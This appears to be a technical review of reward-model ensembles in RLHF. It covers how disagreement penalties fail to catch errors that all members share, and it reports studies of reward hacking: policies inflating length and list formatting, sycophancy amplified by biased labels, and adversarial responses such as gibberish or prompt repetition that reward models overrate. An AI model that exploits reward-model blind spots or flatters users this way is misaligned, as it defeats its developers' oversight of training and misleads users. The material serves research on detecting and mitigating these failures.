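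The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the policy. The reward came from the ten output layers on a shared Gemma-2B model described earlier, and a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 supplied the true reward. The researchers trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted KL term. Both groups maximised the ensemble's mean score, so the comparison separates the effect of using variance from the effect of averaging. The researchers chose the KL coefficients (0.2 and 0.05) to produce similar divergences in the two groups.

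The average true reward was 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the variance-weighted version, a difference that was not statistically significant. The variance-weighted runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 compared with 0.28, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. For a developer who can do only one training run, the lower risk could matter more than a small gain in the average.

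This is still limited evidence about overoptimisation. Each run lasted only 192 steps, and the paper reports the final rewards, not whether the true reward rose and then fell. All the policies were trained against the same ten output layers, so the spread between runs came from chance in sampling and PPO. The paper's mathematical argument instead concerns what would happen if the errors in the reward were drawn afresh. It assumes these errors are independent across responses and average to zero, which excludes a consistent bias towards some kind of response.

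The same paper reports lower risk for policies with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but those experiments did not use an ensemble. The researchers asked a language model what range of scores a diverse population might give a text for its aesthetic value, then used the width of the range as the uncertainty and its midpoint as the true reward. This uncertainty represents differences of taste, and the evaluation could not reveal errors in the language model's own judgement.

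### Five public reward models and 32 candidates

The August 2026 audit by Afrin and Shihab compared the rules on five recent public reward models from three model families: three versions of DeBERTa, one model based on Gemma-2B and one based on Mistral-7B. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. These answers are either right or wrong, so the evaluation did not depend on another reward model. Afrin and Shihab chose the penalty coefficient on one set of problems and tested each rule on 120 others.

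The mean selected a correct answer for 12 of the 120 problems (10.0%), and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation did so for 13 (10.8%). The worst-case reward also scored 10.8%, and the best single judge scored 7.5%. None of the rules was clearly better or worse than the mean. Using all five judges beat using one by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over the choice of judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

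There was room for improvement, since about 37% of the test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The rules differed more in how far the winning answer's score exceeded its quality. Every alternative to the plain mean, including the disagreement penalty, overstated the winner's quality more than the mean did, except a weighted average designed to reduce the judges' combined error.

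The test has little power to detect a modest benefit, because only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, the search was short, and no policy learned to exploit the judges. The result is reasonable evidence that the penalty makes no dramatic difference when choosing among a few dozen candidates, but much weaker evidence about its effect in reinforcement learning.

### A penalised reward in a commercial system

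By November 2026, the penalised reward had reached a commercial product, though not a language model. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance, describes a system that chooses and orders the products, videos, livestreams and advertisements shown to a shopper. It builds the list one item at a time, as a language model writes a sentence word by word. An ensemble of reward models, trained on records of user behaviour, predicts how well a complete list will do on clicks, orders and sales. The models start from different random weights and receive batches of training data in turn, so each trains on a different part of the data.

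For each of these three objectives, the system subtracts 0.01 standard deviations from the members' mean score. It then rescales the results across the lists generated for the same request and combines them with a prediction of repeat purchases, which has no disagreement penalty. In live tests against ByteDance's previous system, sales per user rose by 2.63% and repeat purchases by 2.03%.

Those gains are almost no evidence of the penalty's effect, because the new system also replaced the old model, its rules and its training method. *OneTrans-GSR* states that its comparison of a single reward model with the ensemble does not isolate the penalty either. The coefficient, k = 0.01, is also so small that the penalised reward is in practice very close to a plain average. By the earlier formula, a hack raises the penalised reward if it fools more than 0.01% of the members, so fooling any one of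 them is enough. If one member of five overrates a list by a point, the mean rises by 0.2 and the penalty subtracts only 0.004.

### Larger language models

The largest models in this group of experiments had 34 billion parameters. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) used them in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* to test PEPO, a method based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. PEPO takes the worst case across an ensemble when generating responses, instead of subtracting a standard deviation during training. It divides the preference data into separate parts and trains one low-rank adapter on each. For every possible response, it takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives, after correcting for each policy's general level, and rescales these values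 to add up to one.

Suppose two policies give a response probabilities of 10% and 2%. Ignoring the correction and the rescaling, PEPO uses 2%, so a response becomes likely only if every member gives it a high probability. The rescaling would require adding up the lowest values over all possible responses, which is impossible for text. PEPO instead draws a response from a proposal model, such as one of the members, and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by the proposal model's probability. If the first policy were the proposal model, the response in the example would be accepted one time in five. Generation therefore takes longer when the members disagree, whereas a penalty applied only during training doesn't slow generation.

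Barla and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of prompts and responses, PEPO can compete with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. Ordinary DPO needs the data to cover the responses of every possible policy for a comparable guarantee. They also report consistent improvements over DPO at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results at 34 billion. This supports pessimism based on ensembles at a larger scale than the 2023 studies did. But PEPO changes the training loss as well as adding an ensemble, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from taking the lowest value. They also do not test the mean minus the standard deviation.

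The direct comparisons between that penalty and the plain mean used much smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a summarisation policy with 770 million parameters, and the 2026 audit used a generator with 360 million. Afrin and Shihab call it "unestablished" whether their findings extend to frontier-size generators.

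## Reward hacks that every member approves

An ensemble can reduce reward hacking only when some of its members score a bad response correctly. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for hacks that ensembles do not stop. They compared responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning to the starting policy's responses and to the human preference data, and picked out five large changes. They then tracked each change while training policies on an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter reward models and on each member alone.

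| Task | What changed | In the preference data | With the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers written as lists | About 8% of preferred and rejected answers alike | About 50% |
| TL;DR | Length of summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| TL;DR | Text copied from the post | Preferred summaries copied slightly more | Doubled |
| XSum/NLI | Length of summaries | No preference pairs | Fell rapidly |
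| XSum/NLI | Numbers in summaries | No preference pairs | Fell rapidly |

The measure of copying was the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both the post and the summary. Both XSum/NLI changes are easy ways to score well for factual consistency, because a short summary with no figures contains few claims that could contradict the article.

These runs used the members' mean score as the reward, without subtracting the standard deviation, so they did not test the penalty directly. The members behaved so similarly, though, that the results suggest the penalty would also fail. The evidence for this is strong for the news summaries, where training on any member produced the same changes.

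The inference is weaker for lists, which rose to about 50% in the policy trained on the ensemble but in only three of the five policies trained on its individual members. If only those three members reward lists, and all by the same amount, the earlier formulas imply that the penalty would remove about four-fifths of the gain with k = 1 and all of it with k above about 1.2. It is also possible that all five members reward lists but two of the policies never learned this during training.

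Members can share a mistake for at least three reasons. The labels may favour the wrong thing, the members may all extend a weak but real preference too far, or the pretrained model they start from may have a blind spot. The remedy depends on the cause.

### Labels that favour the wrong thing

The XSum/NLI labels covered only factual consistency, so they did not train the reward models to score informative summaries higher. Labels can also be biased on the quality they are meant to measure. People comparing two answers sometimes favour the one that agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong. A reward model that fits their choices will reward sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

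In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this bias carries over into the reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they compare each answer that agrees with the belief to each answer that corrects it. If people prefer the agreeing answer with probability p, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). When the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences correctly, the average of these log-odds equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. If this difference is positive, light optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy.

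Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower mean reward than correcting answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds in their favour are about −0.09, so correcting answers get the higher mean reward.

The derivation assumes unlimited preference data, with which every member of an ensemble would learn the same reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The members would then have no disagreement to penalise, even though they would all still share the bias. Collecting more labels from the same people therefore makes a disagreement penalty less useful against sycophancy.

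Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and this share was similar across reward model architectures. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on these prompts and less so on the rest. They did not trace the scores back to the labels, so part of the reward models' bias could have come from pretraining.

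### A weak preference carried too far

Labels can also reflect a reasonable preference that optimisation exaggerates. People who compared summaries of Reddit posts slightly favoured the longer ones, which may well have been better, but nothing in those comparisons suggests they wanted summaries twice as long.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the structured response log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, higher, and so rank it first in every pair of otherwise equal responses. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of producing the structured response rather than the other would be about 600 times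 the starting model's. Optimising against a reward model that is perfectly calibrated on the preference data can therefore turn a mild preference into a near-certainty.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on this dataset, two based on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible, and asked people to judge the same pairs. The models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time. The gap between 65.5% and 89.5% overstates the problem, because the two figures come from different pairs. People also preferred structure in the rewritten pairs, and the models' choices conflicted with the human majority only about 15% of the time.

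Jargon is a clearer example. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, a very slight preference. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority more than half the time. Across the five features studied (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

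All four models learned from the same labels, so changing the model family might not have made them disagree, just as the members in the earlier linear example agreed about length.

### A blind spot in the pretrained model

Neither explanation fits the lists in the Helpfulness task well, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The five members came from separate pretraining runs but shared an architecture and a text corpus, so a habit picked up in pretraining may be the cause, though Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this.

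*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that reward models get preferences from pretraining. It describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one from Gemma and the other from Llama. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

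They then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), with identical data and settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially seemed to require about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after training on 100,000 pairs.

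These differences in values were measured with single words and are not reward hacks, but they show how an ensemble can acquire a preference that is not in its training labels. Five reward models fine-tuned from the same Llama model would probably all favour "Freedom", so their disagreement would not reveal where that preference came from. The members of an ensemble containing both Llama and Gemma models would disagree about it.

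### Similar errors in different model families

Mixing model families exposes a blind spot only if some of the families don't have it. The largest dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered 349 language models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses among the wrong options. In a second leaderboard dataset, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture.

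Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Language models judging free-text answers also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A reward model that resembles the policy might likewise accept the policy's mistakes.

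Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine language models from seven families classified whether one sentence follows from another, is neutral or contradicts it. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of effectively independent votes:

n_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)φ)

With M = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the judges compared pairs of responses, a task closer to what reward models do, φ was 0.44 and the nine judges provided 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number of effective votes above 1/φ, or about 2.3 on RewardBench.

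Each of the three most correlated pairs of judges came from two different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

Disagreement was still informative. The panel's majority was right on 63.1% of the sentence pairs where the judges disagreed and 90.9% of those where they were unanimous. But if the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so part of the 9.1% may reflect differences of interpretation.

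All three studies tested language models on fixed questions, without optimising anything against the models, many of which are now old. The earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab used trained reward models and also found that the models' errors overlapped heavily. Using several model families is probably better than using several copies of one, but it provides much less independent evidence than you would expect from the number of models.

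### Penalising unfamiliar responses directly

If the members agree about an unfamiliar response, a developer could measure its unfamiliarity in some other way. AdvPO, the method in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), does this with a single reward model. It treats the embedding e of a prompt and response as reliable and only the weights of the output layer as uncertain. The uncertainty of a score is then

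b√(e'M⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ ee'

Here M is a matrix, not the number of members. The sum runs over both responses in every training pair, and b sets the size of the confidence region. The formula resembles the earlier one for linear reward models, but it sums the embeddings of individual responses rather than the differences between paired responses. A feature that always appears in both responses of a pair therefore counts as familiar, even though the labels contain no information about its value.

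AdvPO does not subtract this uncertainty from each response's reward. It compares the policy's responses with a set of reference responses, such as answers written by people, and looks for the plausible output weights that make the policy's average lead over them as small as possible. Solving this problem gives a penalty for each response of

b · e'M⁻¹g / √(g'M⁻¹g)

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The penalty falls on whatever the policy has changed relative to the references, and it is larger for kinds of change that were rare in the preference data. If the policy's summaries have grown longer than the references, extra length costs reward, even if an ensemble would have agreed that longer is better.

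In a test with 7-billion-parameter Llama models as the policy and the reward model, and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, ordinary PPO overoptimised on both a dialogue and a summarisation task. AdvPO kept the gold score high. The researchers then trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies' responses:

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost |
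|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
| Variance penalty, three 3-billion-parameter members | 43.0% | 30.5% | 77% | 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74% | 17% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The second row is the fairest test of the uncertainty estimate, because both methods used the reference responses. AdvPO still did better, but on summaries its lead was much smaller than its lead over ordinary PPO, so the references account for much of its improvement over ordinary PPO. The comparison with the ensemble is less informative, because each member of the ensemble was less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model.

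AdvPO works best when the reward model has extended a preference too far. Even then, its penalty grows slowly if the preference data already varied widely in the relevant feature, as it often does in length. It protects less against biased labels, because a flattering answer may closely resemble the preferred answers in the data. It cannot help when the pretrained model gives a good response and a bad one the same embedding, because their scores and uncertainties are then also the same.

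### Fresh labels on the policy's responses

How much fresh human labels help depends on why the members agree. They should work well when the members have all extrapolated a real human preference too far. Suppose the policy's summaries have doubled in length, and people who compare them with shorter ones mostly choose the shorter. Every member can learn from these comparisons where extra length stops helping, which the original data didn't show.

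Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a version that needs no new human labels. They fine-tuned the reward models on additional pairs in which a response with an exaggerated feature was marked as the worse one. The share of choices that conflicted with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the conflicts remained. The average difference between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in the models' RewardBench performance. The developers also had to know in advance which features to correct, whereas labels on the policy's own responses can reveal hacks that nobody expected.

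New labels from the same people will not correct a bias those people have. If they prefer flattering answers, each round of labelling reinforces the reward model's error. Changing who does the labelling might help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labellers favour agreement most strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. If they are right, using independent labellers would produce less sycophantic reward models.

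Shapira and colleagues also think their results support using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which need not inherit annotators' biases. But language models make correlated errors too. On Kohli's sentence tasks, the nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, compared with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 for a panel of ten people.

Relabelling could also correct a blind spot inherited from pretraining, but it may require too many labels. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 pairs of general preference data to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. Fewer pairs should be enough if they target a particular error, but someone has to find that error first.

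### Using disagreement to find bad responses

Instead of penalising disagreement while training the policy, developers can use it to search for errors and then correct the reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version of this Adv-RM. They train a separate, adversarial policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ is the score from the other, the adversarial policy earns

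r₁ − λr₂

as long as r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Setting λ above 1 makes a low second score especially valuable. Without this weighting, the search might find good responses that both models score highly by different amounts.

They keep only the responses with unusually large disagreement, pair each with an ordinary response and mark the ordinary one as better, so no person has to label the pairs. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

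The search found that a 27-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Nemotron 70B, based on Llama, accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B rewarded responses without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had produced a worse response in 100% of the tested cases for the Gemma model, 83% for Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B.

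A Llama judge with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Nemotron 70B, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%. The Llama judge confirmed 99% and 82% of the attacks on the other two reward models. Nemotron 70B is itself based on Llama, so the two models seem to share a blind spot, though one such comparison is weak evidence.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the corrected reward models. With human preference data, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a separate test with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Adv-RM did at least as well as every alternative, including an ensemble's mean score and its mean minus a tuned multiple of the standard deviation. The best gold score improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training stayed stable for longer. The whole process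 took 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 needed for standard RLHF.

Adv-RM can expose a pretraining blind spot if the second reward model comes from a family that does not share it. It cannot directly find an error that both models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both models reward flattery because their training labels favoured it, or both extend a preference for length too far, the adversarial policy gains nothing by producing such responses. Even so, the policies trained with Adv-RM showed little of the usual growth in response length. Some of the adversarial responses may have been long as well as bad, so marking them as worse may also have weakened the reward for length.

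## Why disagreement cannot reveal an error all members share

Neither a disagreement penalty nor a search like Adv-RM's can detect an error that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that nothing calculated from the members' scores can reveal such an error. Their mathematics also shows what disagreement does measure and how much a search for high scores can exploit the errors that remain.

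### Splitting the error in two

Suppose the members' scores are on a common scale, without the offsets described earlier. Member i's score for a response is then the true reward q plus an error with two parts:

rᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

The shared error c is the same for every member, while the individual error uᵢ is specific to member i. Both vary from response to response and average to zero over the policy's responses to a prompt. For simplicity, we assume that c and the uᵢ are independent of one another and every uᵢ has the same variance, Var(u).

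The members' mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Averaging M independent errors divides their variance by M, so the variance of the mean's error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/M

For the disagreement, subtract the mean score from member i's score. Both q and c cancel, leaving uᵢ − ū. The average square of these differences is the σ² of the penalty formula, and its expected value is

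((M − 1)/M) × Var(u)

Only the first expression contains c. Adding members shrinks the individual part of the mean's error towards zero but does not change the shared part.

Suppose there are five members, each with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Root-mean-square disagreement | Effective number of members |
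|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the correlation between members' errors rises from 0 to 0.75, the mean's typical error doubles and the typical disagreement halves. The ensemble with the less reliable mean therefore gets the smaller penalty.

The two numbers swap because the two variances always add up to the error variance of a single member, which is 1 here. A similar identity holds for each response, without any assumption about independence:

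(error of the mean)² = average of the members' squared errors − σ²

The ambiguity decomposition goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the proof. Each member's error equals the error of the ensemble mean plus that member's deviation from the mean. The deviations sum to zero, so the cross term disappears when the errors are squared and averaged over the members.

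Suppose the true reward for a response is 1. If two members score it 0 and 2, each is wrong by one point, but their mean is correct. If both score it 2, each is still wrong by one point and so is their mean, but their disagreement is zero. Disagreement therefore shows that at least one member is wrong, but it does not limit how wrong their mean can be. Krogh and Vedelsby estimated the mean's error by combining disagreement with cross-validation, which requires labelled data.

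The table compares different ensembles, but the penalty affects training through how it varies across responses scored by the same ensemble. If the members' individual errors are Gaussian and equally variable for every response, the disagreement about a response is independent of the mean's error, and the penalty only adds noise. The penalty is useful if individual errors are larger on some kinds of response, or if they are skewed, as when a hack greatly inflates one member's score, but it still does not respond to an error that all members share.

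### The effective number of members

The last column of the table is

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Kohli's formula for effective votes can be applied to the accuracy of a mean score. With a correlation of 0.75, five members are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only 1.33.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar measurement from a system that labels product data for online shops. Its panel had 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

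Weighting the judges differently recovers little of the accuracy lost because they are not independent. Kohli tried two established methods, one of which gives more accurate judges more weight. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

### The identification limit

Low disagreement can mean that the members are accurate or that they share their errors. To see why the scores cannot distinguish the two, take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the policy's responses to each prompt. Add it to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error. Member i's score becomes

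(q + h) + (c − h) + uᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

which is exactly what it was before. The mean, the standard deviation, the minimum and every other statistic of the scores also stay the same, although the true reward and the shared error have changed.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a frank one, and all five members score the flattering answer 2 and the frank one 1. These scores may match the true rewards. But the true rewards may instead be 1 for the flattering answer and 2 for the frank one, in which case every member overrates the flattering answer and underrates the frank one, each by one point. The members agree in both cases, but in the second case training makes the policy worse. Adding members, prompts or unlabelled responses cannot show which case is true, because the larger set of scores could also be either correct or wrong in a way all members share.

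An assumption about how errors arise makes it possible to estimate judges' error rates from their agreement alone, but the assumption may be wrong. One common method assumes that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this method to pairs of language models judging film reviews. For most pairs, an estimate intended as an upper limit on the rate of shared errors was below the measured rate.

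Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error.

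The consistency check was tested on 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, 8–37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but the check could certify only 2–11% as false. A model trained to answer consistently would rarely fail the check, however many errors it shared with other models. The method also has no obvious counterpart for qualities such as helpfulness, since two opposite replies can both be unhelpful.

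### How search exploits the remaining error

In best-of-n sampling, the winning response has the highest sum of true reward and error, so its error tends to be above average. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, Var(c) + Var(u)/M. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the mean overstates the winner's true reward on average by at most

√(2v log n)

To derive this, write z₁, …, zₙ for the mean's errors on the n candidates. For any positive number t, exp(t × max z) is one of the terms exp(t zⱼ), so it cannot exceed their sum. If the errors have Gaussian-like tails, each term averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms then gives

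average of max z ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). The winner's error is at most the largest error, so the same bound applies.

For the five members in the table and 32 candidates, the bound doubles from 1.18 points at a correlation of 0 to 2.35 at 0.75. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 12,500 raises the bound by only 65%.

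A second bound shows that the highest-scoring candidate's true reward is, on average, at most 2√(2v log n) below that of the best candidate. Neither bound implies that the true reward falls as n grows. Gaussian errors unrelated to the true reward slow its improvement but don't reverse it. Gao and colleagues ruled out similar random noise as the cause of overoptimisation.

The bounds assume that the errors average zero over the distribution the candidates are drawn from, and that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v. Errors with variance v can still have heavier tails. The candidates' errors need not be independent, and the search may adapt to earlier scores if both conditions hold at each step. Reinforcement learning can violate these conditions by moving the policy towards responses that the members overrate on average. The bounds therefore apply to best-of-n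 sampling but give no guarantee for a policy trained with PPO.

The bounds are also loose. In simulations with Gaussian errors, the winner's average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of true reward never exceeded 12% of its bound.

With real reward models, averaging reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of response. Afrin and Shihab compared one reward model with an ensemble of four reward models from three families, and measured quality with a separate Llama-based reward model. When choosing among 32 responses from a 360-million-parameter generator, averaging reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 points and the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate from 1.80 to 1.62. A 500-million-parameter generator gave similar results. These differences are only descriptive, because the saved results did not allow a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

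### What a very large ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Apple researchers Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), proves a theorem about policies trained with a KL penalty. The theorem treats the ensemble members as independent random draws from a training procedure and assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum of its training objective. Let r̄ be the average reward function over all the models that the procedure could produce. As the number of members M grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean score approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and the bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

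The proof first shows that similar reward functions lead to policies with similar true rewards. For two bounded reward functions r and s, the resulting policies' true rewards differ by at most

C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square difference between r and s)

where both quantities in brackets refer to the starting model's responses. The second step is the familiar rule for averages. The mean of M independent draws differs from r̄ by an amount that typically shrinks as 1/√M. Putting the ensemble's mean and r̄ into the inequality gives the result.

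As the ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the best one available under that KL penalty if r̄ equals the true reward. If r̄ is biased, it approaches the policy that best exploits the biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain the "herding" in Eisenstein and colleagues' title.

The training procedure determines which errors r̄ contains. If the members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, r̄ contains the errors they inherit from their shared pretrained model. If the members also come from different pretraining runs, errors specific to one run average out, but errors from the text corpus and the preference labels remain.

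The theorem does not give a practical ensemble size, because C can be very large. If the scores lie between −B and B, C can reach exp(2B/β)/β, where β is the KL coefficient. For B = 1, this maximum is about 7 at β = 1 and about 110,000 at β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

The theorem is about the plain mean, but subtracting the standard deviation would not remove the bias either. As members are added, the standard deviation of their rewards for a response approaches the standard deviation across all the models the training procedure can produce. If all of them overrate the response by the same amount, the standard deviation is zero, and the response keeps its full undeserved reward.

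### Can disagreement still indicate shared errors?

Disagreement does not include shared error, but the two could still be correlated, because both shared and individual errors may grow as responses become less like the training data. If the shared error's standard deviation were always three times the individual error's, the typical error of a five-member ensemble's mean would be about 3.4 times the root-mean-square disagreement, for familiar and unfamiliar responses alike. Disagreement would then be higher for riskier responses, and a developer could compensate for the missing shared error by raising k.

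The identification limit does not rule this out. It means that the scores cannot confirm it or supply the factor of 3.4.

Research on image classifiers provides some support for using disagreement to estimate error. Earlier experiments found that when the type of image changes, classifiers' error rates on the new images are often a linear function of their error rates on the old ones, and their disagreement rates then follow the same line. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions for this pattern in a simplified model, and tests on three image datasets were consistent with the theory. In such cases, disagreement can help estimate the error rate on new data without new labels.

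How closely disagreement matches the error rate depends on what the models share. In one set of experiments in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), pairs of classifiers trained on different data disagreed on 69.8% of images, close to their error rate of 68.2%. Pairs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 59.5%, with an error rate of 68.1%, and pairs that differed only in the order of their training data disagreed on 58.8%, with an error rate of 67.9%. Most reward ensembles resemble the last two cases, since their members learn from the same preference pairs.

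A follow-up, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), casts more doubt on using disagreement to estimate error on unfamiliar data. This estimate relies on the ensemble being calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration was worse for images on which the members disagreed more, and worse again when the type of image changed. Checking calibration also requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

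Both lines of work estimate average error over a dataset, but the penalty works only if disagreement indicates error on individual responses. *POETS* (2026) tested this in molecular design. For each molecule that its language models generated, it compared the ensemble's variance with the squared error of the ensemble's mean, measured against an oracle that supplies the true score. It reports that the uncertainty was well calibrated. But this task has no human preference labels that could give every member the same bias. The closest evidence on human preferences comes from Gleave and Irving, who found disagreement only weakly related to error, even on responses that no policy had optimised.

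Afrin and Shihab also tried using disagreement to choose training prompts for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Compared with random prompts, the high-disagreement prompts raised a separate reward model's score by 0.023 on average over three runs, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This interval is too wide to show whether choosing prompts this way helps.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

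A direct test would compare disagreement with an independent measure of error on the policy's own responses, at several stages of optimisation. Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting every response, because a correlation coefficient could hide a group of responses with low disagreement and high error. They also recommend checking whether disagreement only reflects something simpler, such as response length.

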